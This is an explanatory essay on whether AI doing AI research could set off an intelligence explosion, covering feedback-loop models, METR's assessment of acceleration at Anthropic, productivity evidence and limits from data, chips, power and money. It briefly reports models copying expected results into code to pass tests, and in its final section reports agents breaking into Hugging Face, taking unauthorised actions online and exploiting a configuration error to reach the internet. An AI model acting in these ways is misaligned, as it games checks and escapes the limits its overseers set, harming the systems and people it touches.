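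The 10-fold rate is Ho's best guess for all of training. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he points out that earlier analyses used overly conservative rates, and that correcting them makes a runaway acceleration look more likely. But those analyses also ignored methods whose benefits depend on scale, and he says accounting for these would make it less likely.

Such methods also weaken the assumption that better methods and more chips have the same effect on capability. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. Better methods then raise capability only until efficiency equals training compute. They also suggest that laboratories may have found methods that suit large training runs because their compute was growing. If compute stopped growing,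 laboratories might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university groups already do to some extent.

Even an accurate figure for one company could leave out part of the loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a similar threshold and extends it to several laboratories that learn from one another. Suppose two laboratories each have a loop of strength 0.6, and each gains another 0.5 from improvements at the other. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but their combined strength of 1.1 is enough to sustain it.

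### Why Ramez Naam sees a larger gap

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, argued in a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. If he measures strength in the same way, his figure implies a current strength of 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is enough to sustain the loop. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate implies that it would need to be less than twice as strong.

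The last two rows of the table show how easily this gap can arise. Limiting the fourfold gain to labour makes the loop about 5 times too weak, and also halving the gain makes it about 11 times too weak. These figures are reconstructed from Cunningham and colleagues' inputs, not taken from Naam's own working, but they show that the two sides could use the same condition and still differ this much by disagreeing only about how much AI helps researchers and how much researchers can do without more chips.

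Naam puts less trust in reports of large productivity gains. He relies on OpenAI's records of how often its models finish real research tasks without human help. The models succeeded on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and on 80% of tasks that would take around 15 minutes. They did no better in July 2026 than over the first seven months of the year as a whole. Based on public benchmark scores, Naam would have expected GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's 2026 models, to succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 4 hours.

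These records are good evidence that OpenAI can't yet leave its research to AI. They are weaker evidence about the strength of the loop, because a model that needs frequent correction may still make a researcher much more productive. The condition depends on how much research speeds up with each new model, which a success rate without human help doesn't measure.

His other main argument is that improving AI has diminishing returns at every step, even if AI does all the research and coding. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam extends this argument to many agents working in parallel. He concludes that more agents solve many problems faster, but that their advantage on harder problems shrinks very quickly and may disappear.

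Cunningham and colleagues cite similar evidence from a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' result comes from a single run on one well-defined task, so it is weak evidence about research in general, and a more capable model's gains might level off later.

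Others have reached Naam's conclusion by looking at spending. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last. They infer that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Rising cost is evidence of diminishing returns, but showing that the return is below 1 requires comparing growth rates.

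### Full automation is a different threshold

The feedback condition contains no term for the share of research that AI does, though many people still treat the full automation of AI research as the moment when an intelligence explosion would begin. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would certainly set off such an explosion.

Acceleration could therefore start while people still choose the projects and check the results. It would be enough for each ECI point to make people and AI agents together 15% more productive. Burtsev similarly argues, about human review, that a laboratory keeps most of the gain if it evaluates AI-generated ideas efficiently and uses the good ones in its next model. Even with very independent agents, it may lose most of the gain if their results often fail its checks.

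Full automation would not guarantee acceleration either. In the simplest model, doubling efficiency lets a laboratory run twice as many AI researchers on its chips, so h × c is 1 and whether progress accelerates depends on the return to research. Progress continues at a constant rate if the return is exactly 1 and gradually slows if it is 0.96, even with no tasks left for people.

The effect of an extra ECI point on research depends on how much of a laboratory's budget goes to experiments. By estimates that Cunningham and colleagues consider out of date, one extra point makes a set of AI researchers as productive as running about 15% to 30% more copies of them. If a laboratory chooses its inputs efficiently, each input affects research in proportion to its share of spending. Suppose AI has replaced all the people, so the budget covers only AI researchers and experiments. If the whole budget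 went to running AI researchers, an ECI point would raise research input by 15% to 30%, or from just below the threshold to almost twice the threshold. If half the budget went to experiments, the gain would be 7.5% to 15%, which is just below the threshold at best.

Full automation could still cause a very large jump in research effort. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. In one set of research tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on work that would take a person up to a day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten either way, while the leading companies employ thousands. This would make research much faster for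 a while, within whatever limit experiment compute imposes, but progress would keep accelerating afterwards only if the feedback loop were strong enough.

### How fast, and how far?

Chan and colleagues conclude that the evidence, though preliminary and mixed, is consistent with an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, in which AI would compress years of progress into months or less. Chan's co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

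They also estimate how fast progress could accelerate. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's results across the three fields gives λ = 1.40 and 1 − φ = 1.01, for a return of about 1.4. If research is fully automated and nothing else slows it, each doubling of efficiency makes progress 31% faster, because 2^(1.40 − 1.01) is about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. Progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

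This result depends mostly on the assumption that nothing else limits progress. If chips are fixed and labour's share of research input is one third, λ falls to 0.47, and each doubling makes progress 31% slower instead of 31% faster. Ho and Whitfill also consider a λ above 1 unrealistic, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. Their 90% interval for the return runs from about 1.1 to 3.2 for language models, and the intervals for the other two fields include values well below 1.

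Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates come from years when compute was growing quickly, which probably makes them too high. They also give reasons the true return could be higher, including post-training gains that most estimates omit. They note that a software-driven explosion would be impossible if experiments had to grow in proportion to frontier training runs. The second of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ rests on the assumption that experiments must grow this way, which remains unsettled.

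Forethought simulated what would follow full automation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025). They ran the model many times, each time drawing a random value for each uncertain quantity from a set range. Within each range, equal ratios are equally likely, so a value between 1 and 2 is as likely as one between 2 and 4. Davidson and Houlden assume that efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten after full automation before reaching its limits. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this improvement would be worth 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent rate, which includes progress from adding chips.

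The simulation shows which combinations of assumptions produce a short burst and which a long one. But its results depend on full automation, and drawing values at random from the ranges can't make up for the lack of evidence behind them. Davidson and Houlden also rely heavily on estimates of the return by Besiroglu and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill use a method that Besiroglu helped develop, and Davidson is one of Chan's co-authors. Agreement between these studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups using separate data.

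Chan and colleagues' figures show why such a model has to include limits. If each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, the total time stays under 19 months, however many doublings there are. A millionfold increase takes about 20 doublings. The first nine take 17 months and the other 11 take less than two. The final doubling takes less than a day, yet a frontier training run can now take three months or more.

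Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows mathematically that progress can't approach infinity at a definite date unless the time needed to go round the loop rapidly approaches zero. This makes the most extreme outcome harder to reach than the economic models suggest. Progress could still be very fast without it, because Ord also identifies patterns of growth that are faster than exponential but remain finite at every date.

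In Burtsev's model, the time between generations of AI also limits how quickly gains can build up. If an improvement leads to a gain 1.5 times as large in the next generation, and a generation takes six months, the effect can grow by at most a factor of 2.25 a year, however many researchers the laboratory has. Just above the threshold, such growth would be hard to tell from ordinary progress. Rapid progress is poor evidence that a laboratory has crossed the threshold, because more staff and chips can also produce it.

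### The figures that laboratories could publish

Much of the disagreement is about quantities that AI companies could measure. Cunningham and colleagues have listed data they think companies could share publicly.

| Quantity | Public evidence so far | What companies could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Estimates of 3- to 10-fold a year, with uncertain compute figures since 2024 | Training compute of newer models, and efficiency at several scales |
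| Growth of research input | Total staff numbers and estimates of chips | Researchers and engineers counted separately, by seniority |
| Shares of research spending | Some estimates for staff and experiments, none for inference compute used in research | Spending on people, data, experiments and running AI researchers |
| Gain in research input from more capable AI | Surveys and a few benchmarks | Trials that compare research productivity with successive models |
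| AI's own contribution | Scattered reports from companies | The share of technical advances that AI produces |

The spending shares would be especially informative because they help determine whether a fourfold gain in labour productivity means a loop of 0.56 or 0.19. Companies would also need to publish total research spending with a suitable price index. Chip prices fall rapidly while wages do not, so spending in dollars is a poor measure of how much research it bought.

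Chan and colleagues think governments should consider requiring standardised reports of this kind, with access for outside auditors. Some companies already publish figures voluntarily, but these are incomplete and hard to compare. Existing laws either don't properly cover the use of AI inside companies or don't specify which measurements to report.

Companies would have to report the figures regularly, because the formula g_A/g_R gives the return to research only while efficiency grows at a roughly steady rate, and an acceleration would end that. Research input may already be growing unusually fast, since OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left this inference out of their estimate because they didn't know how large its share was.

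## What has happened to the pace of progress since AI began doing AI research?

AI companies rarely let outsiders see how fast their research is moving. Anthropic gave METR access from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of any increase came from AI. METR published its conclusions on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

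### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The METR team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. They studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 employees. They did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, and Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

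The main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to METR's summary, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Three of the models behind this estimate have never been released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and reports that their training ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October, respectively. Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at the public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The newer, unreleased models make a lasting change more plausible.

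The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give accelerations from 1.1, which would be hard to notice, to 2.9. METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

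The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the comparison could understate real progress.

METR judges that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. This range is a judgement based on all the evidence the team saw, including interviews and private data. Most but not all of the team agreed with the central figure.

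According to a German translation of METR's text on uncutnews.ch, the estimate could be too high because the AECI concentrates on verifiable tasks, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It could be too low because some growth rates have risen further recently and the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than models' real-world effects.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. That evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which would help separate the effects of research effort and compute. METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the disagreement.

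Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a report with Anthropic's analysis in the coming weeks.

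### Why Anthropic had reported less than a doubling

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, and later put it at about 1.7 in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR said its own figure was higher because it included data from new, unreleased models.

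The timing probably explains why the September card found no sustained doubling. A trend that began in October 2025 had less than a year of data, and Model 4 was either still in training or had only just finished. One strong model can raise the latest score without changing the long-run rate, so it takes several in a row to show that the rate has changed. Even now, the evidence depends heavily on three models that nobody outside Anthropic can test.

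Whether the figure is 1.7 or 2 matters in practice because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more dangerous, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Ajeya Cotra, 2026), meeting the threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It also requires that automated research, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs, is plausibly the cause.

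Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its S-1, the document it filed before selling shares to the public. Different baselines could explain part of this disagreement. METR compared recent progress with the rate over a fixed period, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic's fastest earlier rate was 20% higher than the rate METR used, a 1.9-fold speed-up would count as only about 1.6-fold under the policy.

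METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed their early warning threshold.

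### What caused the acceleration?

Anthropic's training compute kept growing, but METR is confident that its growth did not speed up enough to explain the change. Methods must therefore have improved by considerably more than the headline figure implies.

Suppose half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from more compute and half from better methods. If the pace has doubled and compute still contributes the same amount, methods must now contribute three times as much as before (1.5 instead of 0.5, where the earlier pace is 1). The multiple is 3.4 if methods originally accounted for 42% of progress, as the older estimates of algorithmic efficiency imply, and 2.7 if they accounted for 60%. This calculation assumes that the two contributions add together, and it counts better training data as a method.

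METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic is progressing at twice its old pace, it would still be progressing at 1.2 times that pace without AI's help. METR thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. This argument is more convincing for a single breakthrough than for hiring, since a company can keep adding people. One researcher METR interviewed said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus about AI's share.

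According to another researcher, whose account Brinsa relays, coding a single idea once took up to two days, so the staff left some experiments undone. With AI, they now test many more ideas. In this case, the bottleneck had been the researchers' time, and chips were available to run the extra experiments. METR heard that AI mainly assists people in this way, though there were early signs of more autonomous contributions.

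METR also looked for limits that might stop progress over the next 12 months and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute or data. This is the assessment's most important finding for anyone who expects experiment compute to hold research back soon. It is also one of the least secure, because METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as new information arrived, and Anthropic redacted the details. The finding doesn't apply to a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, because Anthropic's compute was still growing. A doubled pace of progress doesn't show that the feedback loop could sustain itself without that growth.

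### How much research does AI do?

The companies' own measures mostly describe AI's share of the work, not the pace of progress. Anthropic said in September that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude still works under human supervision when it leads, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. But the last tasks to be automated may be much harder than the first, and AI's share of the work may not match its contribution to progress.

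In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system can meet this definition with a good deal of help. The November update of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents finish only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own.

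Success also varies greatly with the type of work. Agents succeed on their own 79% of the time when they monitor training runs, 35% when they launch them and 25% when they write software to run finished models. A laboratory could automate nearly all of its monitoring and still have to wait for people to do the other work.

OpenAI's researchers are using agents more. At the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October, 62% more than in September. That would come to $600,000 over 250 working days. The heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth a day, about twice the September figure. These figures measure input to research rather than progress. They show that researchers find agents worth using when their employer pays, but OpenAI's real costs are presumably lower than its list prices, and some of the increase may come from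 agents trying the same thing many times.

### Slower change on real research tasks

Ramez Naam pointed out in September that, in OpenAI's earlier records, success on short research tasks had hardly improved by July. In the November update, however, success rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on two- to four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four- to eight-hour tasks. Even so, Naam finds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of task OpenAI's systems complete with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than influential forecasts had predicted.

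A rough calculation shows how both claims can be true. It treats the two groups of tasks as lasting 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their midpoints on a scale where each step doubles the length. It also assumes that each doubling reduces the odds of success by the same factor, as in the curves METR uses for its time horizons. The four published success rates then give the following lengths.

| Month | Success on 2–4 hour tasks | Success on 4–8 hour tasks | Task length at 50% success | Task length at 80% success |
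|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 46% | 35% | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The length of tasks that agents complete with 50% success grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. The length at 80% success grew by only 30%. Agents became much better at sometimes completing long tasks, but hardly more reliable on short ones.

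The 80% figures are extrapolated a long way from tasks of at least two hours, so they are weak evidence on their own. They are consistent with OpenAI's earlier finding of 80% success on tasks of around 15 minutes, and far below the four hours that Naam would have expected from benchmark scores. But researchers may have given the agents harder work as the agents improved, in which case the success rates would understate the improvement.

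Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can score, and that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening. METR's AECI result has the same weakness. However, METR's own tests of public models don't suggest a slowdown. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. A laboratory could also speed up its research without more reliable agents, if people can quickly spot and discard the agents' failures.

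### Are researchers really twelve times as productive?

In informal Slack polls in October, which Anthropic staff answered by clicking emoji, they said the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. According to The Indian Express, this was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and because a person's own speed is different from the company's.

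More careful measures give much smaller gains. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts quantity and not quality. Thomas Kwa of METR applied standard economic models to the same figure and calculated that, if each line of code is as good as before, coding agents alone more than double a researcher's total output (Kwa 2026). Others at METR disagree.

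METR (2026) surveyed technical workers about how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but the median increase in value was only 1.4 to 2 times. Speed can increase more than value when, for example, someone uses AI to finish three reports in the time one used to take, but only one was needed.

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep advanced coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If six people with agents produce as much as ten without, each person is about 1.7 times as productive. In a separate question, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's compute. These answers are opinions too, but people have to think about the whole team's output when they choose between agents and colleagues.

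People can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly assigned 16 experienced programmers' real tasks to be done with or without AI. The programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster, as IBM's Japanese-language article *Does AI Really Make Coding Faster?* recounts. They mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the trial is weak evidence of how useful the models of late 2026 are, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed.

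Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what an earlier claim of a fourfold gain would mean. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between its present situation and having no help from AI but technical employees who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. According to the article, this is very unlikely. A twelvefold gain by the same definition would be even more remarkable.

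If the polls were nonetheless right, research effort rose 12-fold while the pace only doubled, which looks like strong evidence that compute is the bottleneck. In the substitution formula, with equal weights on effort and compute, these figures give a ρ of about −0.8. That puts the ceiling on the speedup at about 2.3-fold, so AI could never make research much faster than it already has unless laboratories got more chips.

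The table repeats the calculation with other plausible inputs.

| Gain in research effort | Increase in pace | Weight on compute | ρ | Maximum pace with the same compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 times | 2 times | 1/2 | −0.83 | 2.3 times |
| 12 times | 1.3 times | 1/2 | −2.6 | 1.3 times |
| 12 times | 3 times | 1/2 | −0.19 | 40 times |
| 12 times | 2 times | 2/3 | −0.21 | 7 times |
| 6 times | 2 times | 1/2 | −0.52 | 3.8 times |
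| 4 times | 2 times | 1/2 | 0 | No ceiling |

If the gain is fourfold, there is no ceiling. If it is 1.7, as the OpenAI answers imply, no value of ρ produces a doubling with equal weights, so something besides AI must have contributed. The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on the emoji polls, which are the weakest evidence.

Even with a 12-fold gain, 2 is probably the wrong figure for the pace. The formula describes how fast methods improve, but the AECI also rises when a laboratory trains on more chips. If methods now contribute about three times as much as before, the third row applies and the ceiling is 40. The formula also holds experiment compute fixed, but Anthropic's may have grown during the year.

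The dates don't match either. Staff described their productivity in October, but Model 4 had finished training by then, and much of the research behind it must have happened months earlier with weaker AI. If an improvement takes six months to go from idea to finished model, the effects of October's productivity will appear in spring 2027's models.

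## Could data, power, money or waiting time set the pace instead?

METR foresaw no significant shortage of data or compute at Anthropic over the next 12 months. But a limit that doesn't affect one rich company within a year may still slow the whole industry over a decade. Some limits also have more effect on what AI can achieve in the world than on how fast laboratories can improve it.

### Data that nobody has collected

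Laboratories can make much of their own training data for tasks that are easy to check. A model attempts many mathematics problems, a program checks the answers, and the laboratory trains the next model on the solutions that pass. These synthetic examples are useful because checking an answer is easier than finding it, as Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains. Even a model that usually fails can supply correct solutions for the next model to learn from.

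Laboratories also build practice environments, which work like video games. The model acts, the software awards points, and training reinforces the actions that earned them. A model could play billions of rounds this way. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself.

Both methods need a score that developers can trust. In a 2025 interview with Patel, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic said that mathematical answers and automatic tests of code give a clean signal, while people are poor judges who tend, for example, to favour longer answers. Essays have no comparable test, and Douglas thought AI would help win a Nobel Prize before it wrote a Pulitzer-winning novel because more of the steps in scientific work can be checked. Even code tests are imperfect, since models sometimes find the expected results and copy them into their programs.

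Training on answers approved by an unreliable judge can teach a model mostly mistakes. If a model gets 100 out of 1,000 attempts right, a perfect checker keeps only those 100. A judge that also accepts a fifth of the wrong answers keeps 280, of which only 36% are right.

Money can buy some of the missing data. According to Transformer, AI companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year, compared with tens of billions for compute. Some guess that generating data also uses about 20% of the compute. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds practice environments for several leading laboratories, says human expertise is the main shortage. To train models to resist hidden malicious instructions, for example, his company needs people who are very good at writing such attacks, and few people are. McIntyre sells these environments, so he has some reason to emphasise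 how hard they are to make.

How much this matters depends on sample efficiency. Suppose a skill takes 100,000 examples graded by experts, and the available experts can grade 5,000 a month. Collecting the examples would take 20 months, but a system that needed only a tenth as many could have them in two. Tom Davidson expects automated researchers to find such a learning method quickly, since human learning shows that one exists. He argues that a system able to learn both law and drug discovery quickly would probably have a general method, so it would need only a small sample of human examples in each new field. Cunningham and colleagues cite a related argument from Ho and colleagues that data will not become a bottleneck, because most past algorithmic progress let models learn more from the same data.

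Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, replies that some of the data doesn't exist. Much of what AI researchers and chip engineers know is in their heads, and other knowledge depends on studies that nobody has done. Reed suspects that even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, developers would need months of recordings to begin, and their first attempt would fail. He suspects such delays would add several years to an AI takeoff. His timescale is a guess, but even a model with better sample efficiency can't learn from examples that nobody has recorded.

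Progress is likely to be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI improves rapidly at algorithms, coding and mathematics but much less at the broader work that drives the economy. The same problem can arise within AI research. If two necessary processes each use half the compute and AI cuts one's use to almost nothing, overall efficiency only doubles. Progress then stalls until somebody improves the other process.

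### Chips, power and capital

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold each year, doubling every seven months. Sustaining that growth takes processors, fast memory to supply them with data, buildings, electricity and money, and a shortage of any one can leave the others idle. Only a few companies make the most advanced memory, and new factories and power lines take years to build.

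Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the price of compute, which has historically fallen by about 30% a year, rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. Todd also doubted that Anthropic could keep growing as fast, because too little compute was available. The price rise shows that demand had grown faster than supply, but not whether processors, memory or electricity ran short. METR's finding at Anthropic in the autumn doesn't contradict this, since a company with enough money can outbid others for scarce chips.

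Electricity use would rise quickly even if chips became much more efficient. If each unit of electricity supported 40% more computation every year, growing compute 3.3-fold annually would still multiply power use by about 2.4 each year. At that rate, a company using 1 gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, would need about 73 gigawatts five years later.

Money also limits the growth of compute, because spending on it can't outgrow the economy indefinitely. If the price of compute falls by 30% a year, buying 3.3 times as much as the year before takes 2.3 times as much money. At that rate, an industry that spent 1% of world output on compute would need all of world output in less than six years, assuming 3% annual economic growth. If prices stopped falling, it would reach that point in about four years.

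Long before then, spending on compute would have to stop rising as a share of the economy. Cheaper chips and ordinary economic growth could still increase compute about 1.5-fold a year, doubling it about every 22 months instead of every seven. Even if AI raised economic growth to 10% a year, compute would grow only about 1.6-fold a year. More research effort could help by making chips cheaper or getting more out of each one, but somebody would still have to build the factories and power stations.

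### Revenue that buys more chips

More capable AI can ease these limits by bringing in revenue. A company sells access to a better model, spends the money on chips and trains an even better one. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a feedback loop separate from the automation of research.

Suppose a 1% increase in training compute raises a company's revenue by r%, and the company spends a fixed share of its revenue on compute. If r is above 1, revenue grows faster than compute, so the company can add compute at an increasing rate. Growth could keep accelerating this way even if research methods never improved. If r is below 1, growth slows unless something else speeds it up.

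Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in early 2026. The logarithm of the 2025 revenue growth is 1.3 times the logarithm of the 3.3-fold growth in chips, which seems to put r above 1. But better methods also made the models more valuable. If compute accounted for only half of the growth in revenue, r would be about 0.65. Todd also points out that revenue growth sped up partly because Anthropic, which was growing about 10-fold a year, made up a larger share of the total.

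By late 2026 the loop looked weaker at OpenAI. cash.ch's *OpenAI schafft interne Umsatzziele nicht* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and roughly 20% below the company's target. The figures come from unnamed sources, and OpenAI declined to comment.

OpenAI also depends heavily on investors. It expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, when it hopes to triple its revenue to $105 billion, according to a report by The Information summarised in CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). That implies revenue of about $35 billion in 2026. If revenue roughly equals cash received, total spending would be about $80 billion in 2026 and $145 billion in 2027. Investors or existing reserves would cover more than half of this spending in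 2026, but only about 28% in 2027. Total spending would grow about 1.8-fold in 2027, well below the threefold growth in OpenAI's compute budget in 2026.

Investors can change their minds much faster than anyone can build a power station. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, while cash.ch puts the sum at $107 billion. Either sum is well above OpenAI's cash burn for 2026. But cash.ch reports that investors had become much more worried in recent weeks about whether the industry's spending would pay off. OpenAI was seeking $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after earlier hoping for $1.4 trillion.

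### Work that has to happen in order

A frontier training run can take three months or more, and adding researchers doesn't make it finish sooner. Training adjusts the network in a long series of small steps, each starting from the result of the one before. More chips can process more examples in each step, but beyond a certain point this helps less and less.

Suppose a new generation of AI takes three months of research followed by three months of training. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the cycle falls from 6 months to 3.3, so progress is only 1.8 times as fast. Even instant research would only double the pace. A laboratory could train for one month instead of three, but on the same chips the model would get a third of the training compute. The laboratory could also start work on the next model during the run, though it couldn't yet use lessons from the finished model. More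 research effort can shorten the run itself only by finding methods that need fewer training steps or use the chips better.

Tests on living systems are harder to shorten. To learn whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years, researchers have to follow patients for five years. Ten times as many researchers could test ten drugs at once, but the first result would arrive no sooner. If researchers need the first drug's results to design a second, the two trials take ten years. Better judgement could reduce the number of failed trials. Researchers can also look for early signs, such as a fall in blood pressure, but they eventually have to check that those signs predict the outcome they care about.

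Businesses also learn from slow feedback. Reed gives the example of running a company successfully for decades, which developers can hardly train AI to do when even people can't predict what will work. A thousand copies of a model in a thousand companies could gather a thousand years of experience in one year, but none of them would have seen what a decision led to five years later.

These delays would slow AI software research less, because most of its experiments run on computers. They matter more for transformative AI, which has to change the economy and the pace of science. An AI system might propose a hundred promising drugs in a week, but patients would still wait years for the trials to finish.

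### Slowing down on purpose

AI companies can also choose to slow down, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, as Campus Technology reports in *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Anthropic also halted some reinforcement learning after its agents took unauthorised actions on the internet, according to Nolan's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

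In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI had also held back the release of a new model, but by late November it had launched GPT-6.2.

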